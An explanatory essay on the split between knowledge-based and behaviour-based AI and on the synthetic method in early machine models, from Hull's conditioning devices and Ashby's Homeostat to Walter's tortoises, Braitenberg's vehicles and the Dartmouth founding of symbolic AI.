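# Why knowledge-based and behaviour-based AI split, and how building systems tested each

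## What do knowledge-based and behaviour-based AI each try to build?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that count as intelligent when people or animals do them. Researchers have disagreed about which of those things to start with. From the late 1950s, most started with reasoning. They built knowledge-based systems, programs that proved theorems, played chess and diagnosed illnesses by working through stored statements about the subject. From the mid-1980s, a smaller group started with what an insect can do. They built behaviour-based systems, which are robots and simulated animals that find their way about, avoid collisions and keep their batteries charged while their surroundings change.

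Both groups wanted to build useful machines. They also hoped to learn how natural intelligence works by building an artificial version and watching what it did, an approach known as the synthetic method.

### Knowing about a domain and behaving in one

Pattie Maes, who built behaviour-based systems at the MIT Media Laboratory, compared the two approaches in *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence* (1993). In her account, both aim to synthesise intelligent systems on a computer, and both model largely the same phenomena, such as goal-directed behaviour, prediction and learning, but they differ in emphasis. Knowledge-based AI builds systems that "know" about a problem domain, a bounded subject such as chess or a branch of medicine, and can answer questions about it, while behaviour-based AI builds systems that "behave" in a domain.

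A knowledge-based system typically has one advanced competence, such as diagnosing diseases. A behaviour-based system has several modest competences that have to work together. For example, a robot must walk or roll, navigate, pick things up and survive.

The two kinds of system also differ in how they connect to the world. Maes calls the typical knowledge-based system "closed", because its only link to its domain is a person. The user notices a problem, describes it in the symbolic language that the program accepts, receives a symbolic answer and carries it out. Problems arrive one at a time, and the program does not account for changes that happen while it computes. A behaviour-based system is "open", or "situated", because sensors and motors connect it directly to its domain. People and other machines act in that domain too, so an answer that arrives late may be useless. The system must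 use its own sensor readings to choose which problem to work on next, often while pursuing several conflicting goals.

A knowledge-based system contains declarative knowledge structures, which are explicit statements of what is the case. These remain inactive until an interpreter, the part of the program that applies them, uses them to answer a user's question. Larger designs have a separate module for each function, such as perception, planning or inference. The modules take turns, and they communicate by reading and changing a central representation of the system's beliefs, goals and intentions. Designers make each module as general as they can so that, in principle, they can move the same planner to a new domain and replace only the central representation. Horswill's *Tagged Behavior-Based Systems* describes classical AI in much the same way, as reasoning that consists largely of searching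 and updating a central database of logical assertions.

A behaviour-based system consists of competence modules, each responsible for one small task and each with its own connection to the sensors and motors it needs. The modules all run at once and exchange very simple signals, such as one that blocks another module's command. The system has no general planner, and the modules share no model of the world.

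In Maes's account, a behaviour-based system can contain representations, which are internal states that stand for something in the world. Each module represents whatever its own task requires, which may be very little. An obstacle-avoiding module, for example, might need only a single bit to record whether something is in the way. Two modules' representations may even contradict each other. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who did most to start behaviour-based AI, went further and argued explicitly against representations, as Steels recounts in *Intelligence with Representation*. Maes's milder position is the safer definition, since it covers more of what people built.

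The last difference is what counts as success. A knowledge-based system produces answers, so a user can ask whether they are right and inspect which statements led to them. Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, considers correctness and the ability to inspect the reasoning less important for a behaviour-based system, and proposes a criterion of "good enough". By that criterion, a robot succeeds if it reaches its charging station before the battery dies and gets a reasonable amount of work done between charges, even if it takes a roundabout path. Luc Steels, who ran a robotics group in Brussels, defines success in *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence* (1994) as building physical agents that can maximise their own self-preservation.

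These standards make it nearly impossible to compare the two approaches directly. "Good enough" means good enough for a particular environment and task, and Maes argues that one cannot rank even two behaviour-based designs without specifying the environment and the task. The tasks also differ between the approaches, since a chess program has no battery to keep charged. Maes concluded in 1993 that the approaches are hard to compare because they typically study different classes of problem, and that neither had yet had much success with the other's problems.

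### One surveillance robot, designed twice

Maes sketches how each school would design a mobile robot to watch over some offices, a task that requires travelling from room to room. She compares the two designs but reports no trial in which the robots competed.

The knowledge-based version resembles Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. It works in a cycle:

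1. The perception module processes the readings from the various sensors and merges them into a model of the surroundings. The model records where the robot is, where the chairs and tables are and often which particular chair or table each one is.
2. The planning module takes the model together with the goal, which is to find the door of the current room without hitting anything. It searches systematically through possible actions until it has a list that, according to the model, will achieve this.
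3. The execution module carries out the list. At certain points it may check whether events match the prediction, and if they do not, control goes back to the planner.

A knowledge-based robot's plan depends on its model of the world. If somebody pushes a chair into the robot's path just after the planner has finished, the list of actions will be wrong, but the robot will follow it until the next check. Then the perception module has to correct the model and the planner has to search again, and the chair may have moved again by the time they finish.

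For the behaviour-based version, the designer builds modules one by one. One module recognises doors and steers through them, another follows walls, and another avoids obstacles. Avoiding obstacles matters so much that the designer might install two modules for it, with different sensors. All the modules run in parallel, and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts. Avoiding obstacles comes first, then going through doors, then following walls.

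In the same office, this robot's wall-following module steers while nothing is in the way and no door is in range. When the sensors detect a door, the door module takes over. If a chair blocks the doorway, the robot has no plan to revise. The obstacle module overrides the door module until the way is clear, and then the door module steers again.

Even a behaviour as simple as following walls may take more than one module. Maes cites a robot by Maja Mataric in which one module steers towards the wall when the distance exceeds some threshold and another steers away when the distance falls below one. The robot follows the wall because these two corrections alternate as it rolls forward. Behaviour-based researchers call such a result emergent, meaning that it comes from the interaction between simple parts, or between the parts and their surroundings, rather than from any single component.

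An observer would see a robot making its rounds in a systematic, rational way, but no structure inside the robot corresponds to those rounds. Maes notes that in hand-wired designs like this one, the goals typically exist only in the designer's mind.

Maes thinks Brooks had already shown, in writing and in demonstrations, that the behaviour-based robot would do the job more reliably. That is plausible for getting through cluttered offices, a task that suits the behaviour-based robot. If the night guard wanted to know which rooms the robot had visited, or wanted it to go straight to the office at the far end, the knowledge-based robot could use its model. The behaviour-based robot, as Maes describes it, has no such model, so its designer would have to add some form of memory or map.

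### The same contrast without a robot

Maes wanted behaviour-based AI to extend beyond robots, which dominate its literature. One of her other examples is an interface agent, a program that helps someone with routine work on a computer. In the knowledge-based design, an engineer supplies a model of the user, the user's tasks and the steps in each task. When the user opens a text file called "paper.tex" in an editor, the program infers that the user plans to produce a written document, then plans how to format, preview and print the file. The behaviour-based design has roughly one module per command. The printing module records the situations in which the user has printed something, and offers to print when a similar situation comes up. The program has no representation of writing a paper, but with enough such modules it may appear to understand what that involves.

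Maes's remaining example is a network of computers that has to decide which machine should run each new job. A knowledge-based scheduler would gather the workload of every machine in one place and search for the best allocation. In Enterprise, a system that Thomas Malone and colleagues described in 1988, the machine where a job originates asks the others for bids, they reply with estimated completion times, and the machine with the best bid gets the job. There is no central scheduler whose failure could stop the network. Maes wrote that "one could call" Malone's system behaviour-based. Her use of the term for something so unlike an insect shows that she was defining a way of organising control, whatever the system's physical form.

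### Gershenson's ladder of behaviours

Why should theorem proving and chess have gone to one approach, and corridors and batteries to the other? Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist who worked on simulated animals, suggested that the two had been modelling different levels of behaviour. Gershenson, in *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems*, arranges behaviour in order of increasing complexity, and his earlier thesis supplies most of the everyday examples:

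- **Vegetative** behaviour goes on by default, like breathing or the beating of the heart.
- **Reflex** behaviour follows its trigger every time. A hand jerks away from something hot.
- **Reactive** behaviour also depends strongly on an outside stimulus, but it has to compete with other possible actions and may lose. Someone who is not hungry may eat a slice of chocolate cake because it is there, or may leave it out of vanity.
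- **Motivated** behaviour needs an internal state as well. An animal goes looking for water because it is thirsty.
- **Reasoned** behaviour depends on manipulating concepts or abstract representations. Preparing for a trip requires plans, and plans require some way of standing for places and days that are not yet present.

He adds conscious behaviour above these, but only as speculation.

The levels are cumulative, so simpler behaviours continue underneath the more complex ones. Gershenson imagines himself in a night club, where he breathes, pulls his foot back if somebody steps on it, claps when everyone else claps, asks a girl to dance because he is attracted to her, and then has to think about what to say. When behaviours conflict, the simpler ones usually win. Most people can hold off hunger by reasoning, but few can keep from screaming when they are on fire. Gershenson believes the levels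 evolved in the same order, from simplest to most complex.

Gershenson holds that behaviour-based systems had modelled behaviour up to and including the motivated level, and knowledge-based systems the last level, reasoned behaviour. The robots Steels describes show how a machine can reach the motivated level. Each had an internal variable that rose as its battery ran down, and the higher the variable, the more strongly the robot responded to the light marking the charging station. The lowest level, vegetative behaviour, is an odd inclusion, since Gershenson writes in his thesis that vegetative behaviours do not need modelling.

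Gershenson's scheme distinguishes reflex, reactive and motivated behaviour mostly by what triggers them, but reasoned behaviour by the process that leads to it. The same act can therefore fit two categories. A thirsty man who walks to the kitchen may have worked out where the water is, or he may simply have gone. Gershenson accepts that some reasoned behaviour looks no different to an outside observer, and that apparently reactive behaviour may have motives nobody can see. He calls the borders fuzzy and the scheme "not a final categorization".

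*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses a different ladder, devised by Frederick Crabbe, which grades the information inside a machine from raw sensor signals through maps and logic up to models of other agents. A very simple vehicle can operate entirely at the lowest level by connecting its sensors directly to its motors. A chess-playing robot uses logic and higher levels too, but must return to the lowest level to move a piece. Crabbe's scheme makes clear that a reasoning robot still needs the lower levels, a point that Gershenson's can obscure by assigning levels to different schools of AI.

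### Mixed designs, and neural networks

Maes presented her two types as extremes for the sake of clarity. She said that actual research often lay between them and that intermediate positions were valid. Arkin and MacKenzie deliberately took such a position in *Planning to Behave*, which describes a robot architecture that combines stored knowledge of the world with fast reactive control. They held that symbolic knowledge has a proper use in shaping what a robot does. A surveillance robot built this way might plan its route from a map and use an obstacle-avoidance module to steer around chairs.

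Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, belong to neither camp. In *On the Notion of Cognition*, Gershenson treats them as a separate paradigm, connectionism, which explains cognition by the interaction of many simple processing units and also arose in opposition to the symbolic view. The dispute between symbolic AI and connectionism is therefore separate from the split between knowledge-based and behaviour-based AI, although a behaviour-based robot may well have a small neural network in one of its modules.

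## What is the synthetic method, and what can a built system show?

Engineers and psychologists were using the synthetic method decades before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, and by the 1930s some had thought carefully about what a machine built to test a theory could prove.

### Building in place of predicting

Gershenson, in *Behaviour-Based Systems*, follows Luc Steels in contrasting the synthetic method with the inductive method. In both, a scientist generalises observed facts into a theory. In the inductive method, the scientist then derives predictions from the theory and checks them against the facts. In the synthetic method, the scientist uses the theory to design an artificial system as a substitute for the natural one, runs it, and judges the theory by how closely the system's performance resembles what people or animals do.

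An early example is the "electric dog", a light-following machine from the start of the twentieth century. Damiano and Fleres (2026), in *Systemic Synthetic Modelling*, trace it to the biologist Jacques Loeb's theory of tropisms, which explained an animal's movements towards or away from a stimulus as forced physical reactions. Step by step, a project of this kind goes as follows:

1. The researchers observe a behaviour. Many insects, for example, turn towards a lamp and move straight at it.
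2. They form a theory of what produces it. Loeb's idea was that stronger light on one side of the body makes the muscles of the two sides work unequally, which turns the animal until both sides receive the same light.
3. They build a system that embodies the theory, such as a cart whose steering depends on two light-sensitive cells, one on each side.
4. They run the system in surroundings where the behaviour could occur, here a dark room with a lamp in it.
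5. They compare the cart's path with the insect's.
6. Where the two differ, they revise the theory or the machine and try again.

Damiano and Fleres treat choosing the environment as a separate phase, because the behaviour they care about comes from a system and its environment together.

Even when a theory is clear, its consequences can't always be worked out on paper. In *The Discovery of the Artificial and the Use of Synthetic Method*, Gagliardi gives the example of a falling stone, where they can. After time *t* the stone has dropped a distance of ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so nobody has to simulate the fall. He contrasts this with the Ising model, in which physicists represent a magnet as a grid of tiny elements that each point up or down and affect their neighbours. Except in simple cases, no formula gives the later state of the grid, so physicists have to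 run the model to find it.

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that theories of the brain were often in this position. In *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, Asaro (2006) quotes Ashby's example of the idea that every impulse crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, leaves it readier to pass the next one. According to Ashby, people had known of this idea for fifty years without being able to judge it. Nobody could deduce how a whole nervous system would behave if the process went on for a long time, but they could find out with a working model.

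### Learning machines in the 1930s

William McDougall, a psychologist who opposed mechanical explanations of the mind, had argued that nobody could build a machine that changed its behaviour on the basis of memory. Clark Hull, an American psychologist with some training in engineering, tried to build one. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, reconstructs the device that Hull and a chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced in 1929. It imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog that has often heard a bell just before being fed starts to salivate at the bell alone.

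In the machine, a lamp stood for salivation, and push buttons stood for the food, the bell and other stimuli. The food button always lit the lamp, but the bell button did not at first. The memory consisted of U-shaped tubes of toluene and mercury with heating wires around them. Holding down the bell button for a couple of seconds warmed one tube, so the toluene expanded and pushed the mercury up until it closed an electrical contact. If the experimenter then pressed the food button, current flowed through that contact and warmed another tube, whose rising mercury connected the bell button to the lamp. For a while afterwards, pressing the bell button alone lit the lamp.

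Hull also wanted the machine to show redintegration, his term for an animal's response to any one of several stimuli alone after it has learned to respond to them together. The experimenter pressed two neutral buttons at once during training, and afterwards each lit the lamp separately. But Cordeschi points out that the second button would have lit the lamp even if the experimenter had left it out of the training. That fits a different principle from Pavlov's theory, irradiation, by which a response spreads to stimuli that played no part in the learning. The machine's behaviour therefore fitted both principles, and an observer could not tell from the lamp which one it showed. Hull and an electrical engineer, Robert Krueger, later designed a circuit with storage cells that imitated redintegration better.

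In 1935 another psychologist, Douglas Ellson, built a machine that learned by trial and error. An iron pendulum hung between three electromagnets, and when Ellson switched them on, it swung to the strongest. He chose the weakest magnet as the goal. An automatic device strengthened that magnet whenever the pendulum reached it and weakened either of the others whenever the pendulum went there. Hull had published a table of how an organism should behave according to his theory. The organism in the table needed six trials to find the right response in the first round, then four, then two, then one, and Ellson's pendulum needed the same number in each round.

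Cordeschi thinks this may be the first detailed match between the intelligent performance of an organism and that of a machine. But the organism was hypothetical. Hull had calculated its behaviour from his own assumptions, and Ellson had designed the magnets to follow them. The match showed that a machine could carry out Hull's theory, but not whether a rat would need six trials.

In 1935, the engineer Thomas Ross and the psychologist Stevenson Smith finished a machine that ran a real maze. It had three wheels and travelled along a track with twelve Y-shaped junctions, each with one dead end. On its first run it entered every dead end, backed out and went on. A disc inside the machine turned as it travelled, and a raised or lowered tab on the disc recorded the result at each junction. On its second run the machine followed the tabs and made no mistakes.

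Hull hoped for a future "psychic machine" that would carry a replica of part of the world and use it to anticipate events, but his approach never got beyond simple models of conditioning. In 1943 Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist who admired Hull's approach and wanted to pursue it more consistently, similarly proposed that organisms know the world through an internal model of it. The tabs on Ross's disc could be called such a model, but Cordeschi advises caution, because without a closer definition an internal model might be only a remembered chain of movements.

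Craik distinguished the analytic method, studying the nervous system itself, from the synthetic method, building artificial models. McDougall had also objected that no machine could imitate purposive behaviour, which he described as causation "from in front", as though a future goal were pulling the animal towards it. Craik answered that feedback could produce such behaviour. A machine with feedback measures how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the difference. Its behaviour has a goal, but all the causes lie in the present or the past.

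### Ashby's Homeostat

Ashby began designing his own feedback machine in 1946 and demonstrated it in 1948. He called it the Homeostat, after homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood pressure within the limits it needs. According to Asaro, Ashby built four connected units, mainly from war-surplus radar parts. Each unit had a trough of water on top with a movable needle in it. Each sent a current to the other three and received one from each, and the combined current moved its needle. A unit was stable when its needle rested in the middle of the trough.

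Each unit could also change its own wiring with a rotary switch called a uniselector. While the needle was away from the middle, an electrical charge built up. When the charge passed a threshold, the uniselector moved to another resistance from a set that Ashby had arranged at random, which changed how the unit responded to the others. If the needle still did not settle, the process repeated. Because each unit disturbed the others, the switching ended only when all four needles had settled together. Ashby called a system that behaves this way ultrastable.

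Ashby then repeated some experiments that biologists had performed on animals. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry had cut and swapped muscles in a monkey's arm so that they moved it in the opposite direction, and the monkey had soon relearned to control it. Ashby used a switch to reverse the current in one unit of his machine. The needle moved the wrong way and the machine became unstable, but it settled again after a short search by the uniselector. In another experiment he pushed a needle by hand as a "punishment", sometimes following one rule and sometimes another, and the machine settled into a configuration that suited both rules.

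The Homeostat showed that random search combined with feedback is enough to produce a simple kind of adaptation. Accounts differ on whether Ashby needed a machine to show this. According to LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, nobody could analyse this kind of feedback mathematically. Asaro argues instead that Ashby had the equations before he designed the hardware and could have proved on paper everything the machine proved. Asaro's account is more specific and probably more accurate. He thinks the machine was useful because it made the idea vivid, and because experimenting on it took less effort than working through the mathematics at a time when engineers were still building the first digital computers.

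### Grey Walter's tortoises

Ashby's Homeostat had a great many possible internal states. W. Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain, wanted instead to find out how much behaviour he could get from very few parts. Around 1948, he built two wheeled robots at the Burden Neurological Institute and named them Elmer and Elsie. People called them tortoises because of their shells. Walter described their construction in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953).

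A tortoise had one motor to drive its front wheel and another to steer it. It had only two senses. A light-sensitive cell turned with the front wheel and so always pointed the way the wheel did, and a switch closed when something pushed against the shell. LibreTexts lists the responses that followed from this:

| What the tortoise sensed | What the motors did | What an observer saw |
|---|---|---|
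| Dim light | Drove forward while the steering turned slowly | Exploring |
| Moderate light | Drove forward with the steering stopped | Approaching the light |
| Bright light | Drove forward with the steering at double speed | Veering away |
| A push on the shell | Switched between fast driving with slow turning and slow driving with fast turning | Working its way round an obstacle |

A push on the shell also disconnected the light sensor for a few moments, so the tortoise did not keep driving at a lamp behind an obstacle. The battery's charge determined how bright a light had to be to repel the tortoise, so the lamp in its charging hutch repelled it when the battery was full and attracted it when the battery was low.

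Walter fixed lights to the robots and photographed their paths with long exposures. In one trial he hid a lamp behind an obstacle. The tortoise wandered until it hit the obstacle, went around it, detected the lamp and approached, then circled the lamp at a distance. In another trial he set out two lamps. The tortoise went to one, circled it, and then left for the other. It did not get stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical example that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

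The tortoise's sensor rotated, so it detected one of the two lamps before the other. When the tortoise got too close to that lamp, the bright light made it turn away until it faced the second. It had no mechanism for comparing them. Walter had shown that two feedback loops could give a robot a wide range of lifelike behaviour in a varied environment. His result counted against the assumption that complicated behaviour requires a complicated nervous system, but he did not claim that animals had the same circuits.

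### What follows from success and from failure

Ross had argued in 1938 that a machine that learns proves that a machine can learn, but not that only this kind of machine can. Engineers know that very different mechanisms often give the same result. He complained of a "very persistent mistaken attitude", the belief that anyone who builds a learning machine must think that brains are built the same way.

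A single working machine is enough to show that a certain mechanism can produce a certain behaviour, which makes it a sufficiency test. It gives only modest support to the separate claim that animals produce the behaviour by that mechanism, because it shows that the mechanism is a possible candidate.

Asaro calls the argument from sufficiency fairly weak, but says it was crucial at the time. McDougall and others had said that no machine could learn or have a purpose, and one counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. Once nobody doubted that machines could learn, another machine that learned provided much less evidence.

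How much a success shows also depends on how the behaviour is described. An animal in a maze and Ross's machine both make fewer errors after practice, but the machine went from twelve errors to none in a single run, a perfection that Cordeschi notes is unlike an animal's. Likewise, the monkey and the Homeostat both recovered from a reversal, but that doesn't show whether the monkey searched at random. Asaro defends the Homeostat on the grounds that Ashby was working at a level of abstraction where the exact mechanism was not at issue. That is fair to Ashby, but it limits the comparison with the monkey to that level.

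Failure is harder to interpret than success because no theory specifies a whole machine. Damiano and Fleres list the decisions needed to turn a hypothesis into a working system: how to interpret the hypothesis in practice, how much detail to leave out, what to build the system from, and what to add simply to make it run. When the system does not behave like the animal, any of these decisions may be the cause. Damiano and Fleres recommend revising the theory when the builders cannot attribute the mismatch to the limits of their materials. Making that call requires judgement, and builders who are fond of a theory can always blame the materials instead.

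The Brown University course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* describe a student who wires a light sensor to a motor so that a robot will go faster in brighter light. If the sensor's highest reading is lower than the smallest signal that turns the motor, the robot stands still even under the brightest lamp. The theory linking light and speed may still be sound, but it does not specify how to convert the sensor's scale into the motor's, so the student has to work that out.

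After the Homeostat, Ashby spent nearly seven years on a larger machine, the Dynamic and Multistable System (DAMS), and then gave it up. Asaro, drawing on Andrew Pickering's study of Ashby's notebooks, reports that he did so because he lacked money, faced technical difficulties, needed a clearer idea of which variables the machine had to keep stable, and could not make sense of the patterns it produced. With so many problems at once, the failure of DAMS could not refute any particular theory of the brain.

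The same additions can mislead when a machine succeeds, because the behaviour may come from something the builder added for convenience. The builder can check this by removing or replacing the added part and running the machine again. One advantage of a machine over an animal is that the experimenter can change one part at a time and repeat the test as often as necessary.

Studying the machine does not replace studying the animal. In Gagliardi's view, someone who runs a model and watches it is still working out what the theory implies, so the exercise is closer to a thought experiment than to an experiment. He criticises writers who offer simulations as substitutes for real experiments. Asaro gives physical models more credit, since the Homeostat was a real object whose behaviour needed explaining. The two views are compatible, because an experiment on the Homeostat is a real experiment but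 tests only the Homeostat. Someone who wants to know about monkeys must still compare the machine with monkeys and decide which resemblances matter. The inductive method has the same difficulty at its last step. The synthetic method only postpones it, but gives the builder something definite to compare.

### Braitenberg's vehicles and the observer's mistake

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroanatomist who had counted nerve fibres in flies and synapses in mice, argued that researchers should make more use of building to study the mind. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes a series of imaginary machines, starting with very simple ones.

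One of Braitenberg's vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor runs. If each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg says an observer would call it a coward. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up as it gets closer and runs into it, and the observer would call it aggressive. If light slows the motors instead, a vehicle with uncrossed wires comes to rest facing the lamp and appears to love it.

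Shalizi notes in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* that people could build all these machines and had built very similar ones as early as the 1940s. Hogg, Martin and Resnick (1991) describe in *Braitenberg Creatures* twelve machines they made from LEGO bricks with simple circuits inside.

Braitenberg drew from his vehicles a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the introduction to a computer simulation of them, explains that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. Connecting the coward's two wires takes a minute, but someone who had seen only its path across the floor might propose a memory of past injuries, a map of dangerous places or a calculation of risk. Shalizi adds the hopeful inference that if such a mechanism is so easy to invent, nature's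 own may be less complicated than it seems.

The coward also illustrates what the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier call the frame-of-reference problem. An observer describes behaviour in their own terms, and may then assume that something inside the machine or animal corresponds to the description. LibreTexts explains the problem with Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant's path is long and winding, but much of the winding comes from the pebbles and ridges it has to get round. An observer who ignores the beach will look inside the ant for the cause of all the winding.

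Observers of Walter's tortoises had many chances to make this mistake. Each tortoise had a small lamp that was on while its steering motor ran. When a tortoise faced a mirror, it sensed the lamp's reflection and stopped steering, which switched the lamp off. Without the light, the steering restarted and the lamp came back on. This cycle made the robot flicker and jig in front of the mirror, and Walter wrote that the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". He knew about the lamp, but an observer who did not would have had little reason to doubt that the robot was self-aware.

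Newspapers described the tortoise even less accurately. In February 1948 the *Daily Express* reported that it recognised voices, liked women, disliked men and sulked for days if anyone teased it, according to a cutting in *M. speculatrix*, an online history of the robot. Another report that month, the New Zealand Press Association's *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities*, said it had microphones and temperature gauges. At a scientific meeting in 1955, Walter let his tortoises loose among the audience, and they did go to the women, whose pale stockings reflected more light than the men's dark trousers.

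Braitenberg's law needs two qualifications. First, if it is easy to invent one mechanism for a behaviour, it is easy to invent several, which is a reason not to put much trust in any one of them. Second, a person can build a machine without being able to explain it. Walter observed that nobody could tell what circuit the man-made Homeostat had at a given moment without "killing" it and taking it apart. The Brown course notes make the same point about programs, noting that an engineer with the full wiring diagram may still struggle to explain how it produces the robot's behaviour.

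### Can building teach the builder anything new?

*Synthetic epistemology and ontology* (Dumouchel, 2021) describes an old and still common view that building a system cannot show anything fundamental. On this view, a builder applies existing knowledge, and a machine that works only confirms that the knowledge was sound. Even philosophers who connected knowing with making could think this. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke held that people have certain knowledge of what they make, but they thought of making as something like a proof in geometry, where the maker chooses the premises and the conclusions follow.

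Ellson's pendulum fits this description quite well, since he built Hull's assumptions into it and got Hull's numbers from it. The view is harder to apply to machines that surprise their makers. Dumouchel's main example is from physics. Wilhelm Röntgen was using a device for studying cathode rays when he found that it also produced another kind of ray, which he named X-rays because he did not know what they were. Dumouchel argues that models can lead to discoveries in the same way, because a model is never an exact copy and so can reveal things that nobody set out to model. He calls this process "disciplined serendipity".

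Ronald and Sipper (2001) report that engineers who borrow designs from nature soon run into behaviour that escapes, frustrates or exceeds their intentions. Both of the 1948 machines surprised their makers in this way. Ashby found that the Homeostat still reached a stable state when he tied two of its needles together with string or joined them with a stiff rod, though he had not designed it to do so. He also could not predict on paper how fast it would settle, and once he had built it, he could study the effect of delaying a punishment. Walter had added the tortoise's lamp only to show when the steering was working. The mirror dance and the two tortoises' responses to each other's lamps were accidents.

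A defender of the older view could reply that all this followed from parts the makers already understood. That may be true of the tied needles, but Ashby had not worked out the consequence, and finding it was still a discovery, as it is when a mathematician proves a new theorem from familiar axioms. The lamp is a harder case for this reply because it was not part of Walter's theory. It was in the machine because a physical robot needs maintenance and Walter wanted to see what the steering was doing.

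Walter learned from the mirror that a feedback loop can run through the environment as well as through the machine's own circuits. This suggested something to look for in animals, but only experiments on an animal could show whether its behaviour at a mirror depends on such a loop.

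## Why did early AI start with reasoning and not with animal behaviour?

Ashby and Walter both worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. A researcher who wanted to build intelligence in 1950 could have continued their work by making better robot tortoises. But most of the people who founded artificial intelligence over the next decade wrote programs that proved theorems and played board games.

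### What the stored program made easy

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so new instructions in effect make it a new machine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in a 1950 article on chess what such a computer could do besides arithmetic. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) picks out three of his points: the computer can work on chess positions, circuits or words as well as numbers; it can proceed by trial and error; and its answers can be better or worse, rather than simply right or wrong as in a calculation.

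Trial and error relies on an instruction called a conditional branch, which makes a program's next step depend on earlier results. Shannon's example was "C291, 118, 345", which makes the computer compare the contents of memory boxes 291 and 118. If the first is larger, the computer goes on to the next instruction in the program. If not, it takes its next instruction from box 345.

Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation, used branches of this kind in a program that simulated a child on a shopping trip. He wrote it at Cambridge for EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers. When asked for an article, the program tried simulated shops at random until it found one that sold it, then stored the shop's location. When asked for that article again, it went straight there. It also noted other goods it came across, and Oettinger described this behaviour as a certain "curiosity".

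Ross's maze machine had done much the same thing, but Ross had to build wheels, a track and a disc, while Oettinger only had to write instructions. Oettinger's shops were entries in memory, so they never moved, and there were no wheels to slip. Working in software spared researchers the hardware troubles that helped to defeat Ashby's DAMS. It also removed the physical surroundings, from which Walter had learned something he had not planned to study.

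### Two reasons to simulate a brain

In March 1955 the Institute of Radio Engineers held a symposium on designing machines to simulate the behaviour of the human brain. According to the published transcripts, which the speakers edited, Oettinger said that some people simulated brain functions to build efficient machines to help with intellectual work, while others did it to understand the brain. Cordeschi considers this probably the first clear statement of a distinction that AI researchers still use.

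Oettinger thought copying nature was usually unnecessary for the first purpose. Birds had made people want to fly, but people managed it by quite different means. An engineer who accepts this has no particular reason to study animals. For the second purpose, the computer is a tool for testing hypotheses, so it matters a great deal whether the machine works as the brain does.

Nathaniel Rochester of IBM described a test of the second kind. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that nerve cells that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections and so form groups, which he called cell assemblies. Rochester and his colleagues simulated this on an IBM 701, and no assemblies formed. Hebb's student Peter Milner suggested a change to the theory, and the team got better results with a network of 63 simulated neurons, each connected to about eight others. They later succeeded with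 512 neurons on the faster IBM 704. The simulation had exposed a gap in Hebb's theory, which he had stated only in words. Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts) also ran on the 701, so the hardware did not force researchers to choose symbols over neurons.

Otto Schmitt, a biologist, thought both kinds of program were too rigid. People make quick decisions on poor evidence, as when a driver judges whether the state of the road justifies breaking the speed limit. He wanted machines with a "grey logic" that could handle conflicting and incomplete information, and he doubted that anyone could put the knowledge of what "democracy" is into a computer. Oettinger replied that in principle a programmer could build in "the whole background of explicit existing knowledge" all at once, an assumption that much of symbolic AI would depend on.

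At another conference that year, Walter Pitts, who had helped devise the first mathematical model of a network of neurons, contrasted researchers who imitated the nervous system with those who, like Allen Newell, preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". He expected both approaches to lead to the same result eventually.

### Dartmouth and after

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer meeting at Dartmouth College on what McCarthy named "artificial intelligence". They wanted to explore the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They defined their aim as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

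That definition is a large part of why early AI left out animals. Nobody calls a person intelligent for walking through a doorway without hitting the frame, or for eating when hungry. In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Mitchell quotes the organisers' goals: to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. The last might apply to an animal, but the others hardly do.

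Researchers were still discussing the idea of a machine that learns by acting in its surroundings. In March 1956 David Sayre of IBM imagined placing a machine in an environment that it could affect. It would start with a given procedure, try neighbouring ones, and adopt any that repeatedly did better. But Sayre was speaking at a symposium on computers in science and society, where the problems discussed were production schedules and airline traffic, so the environment he imagined could just as well have been an office.

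The Dartmouth meeting in the summer of 1956 produced little. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that most participants came for short periods that only partly overlapped, and that they did no real joint work. By his account, only Samuel and the team of Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had results from programs. The latter presented the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. McCarthy and Minsky, he wrote, "had theories". McCarthy warned that he was writing from memory and had consulted no documents, but his claim about the programs is plausible because Cordeschi dates the Logic Theorist's hand simulation to December 1955 and its first printed proof to August 1956.

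Minsky himself had started with networks. In 1951 he and Dean Edmonds built a machine of about forty artificial neurons, made from vacuum tubes and connected at random, that learned a path through a maze. He later recalled that the experience helped convince him how hard it would be to capture intelligence with random nets. At a symposium in Teddington in 1958, he contrasted "network" machines with programs that manipulate symbolic expressions, and recommended putting the main effort into the programs.

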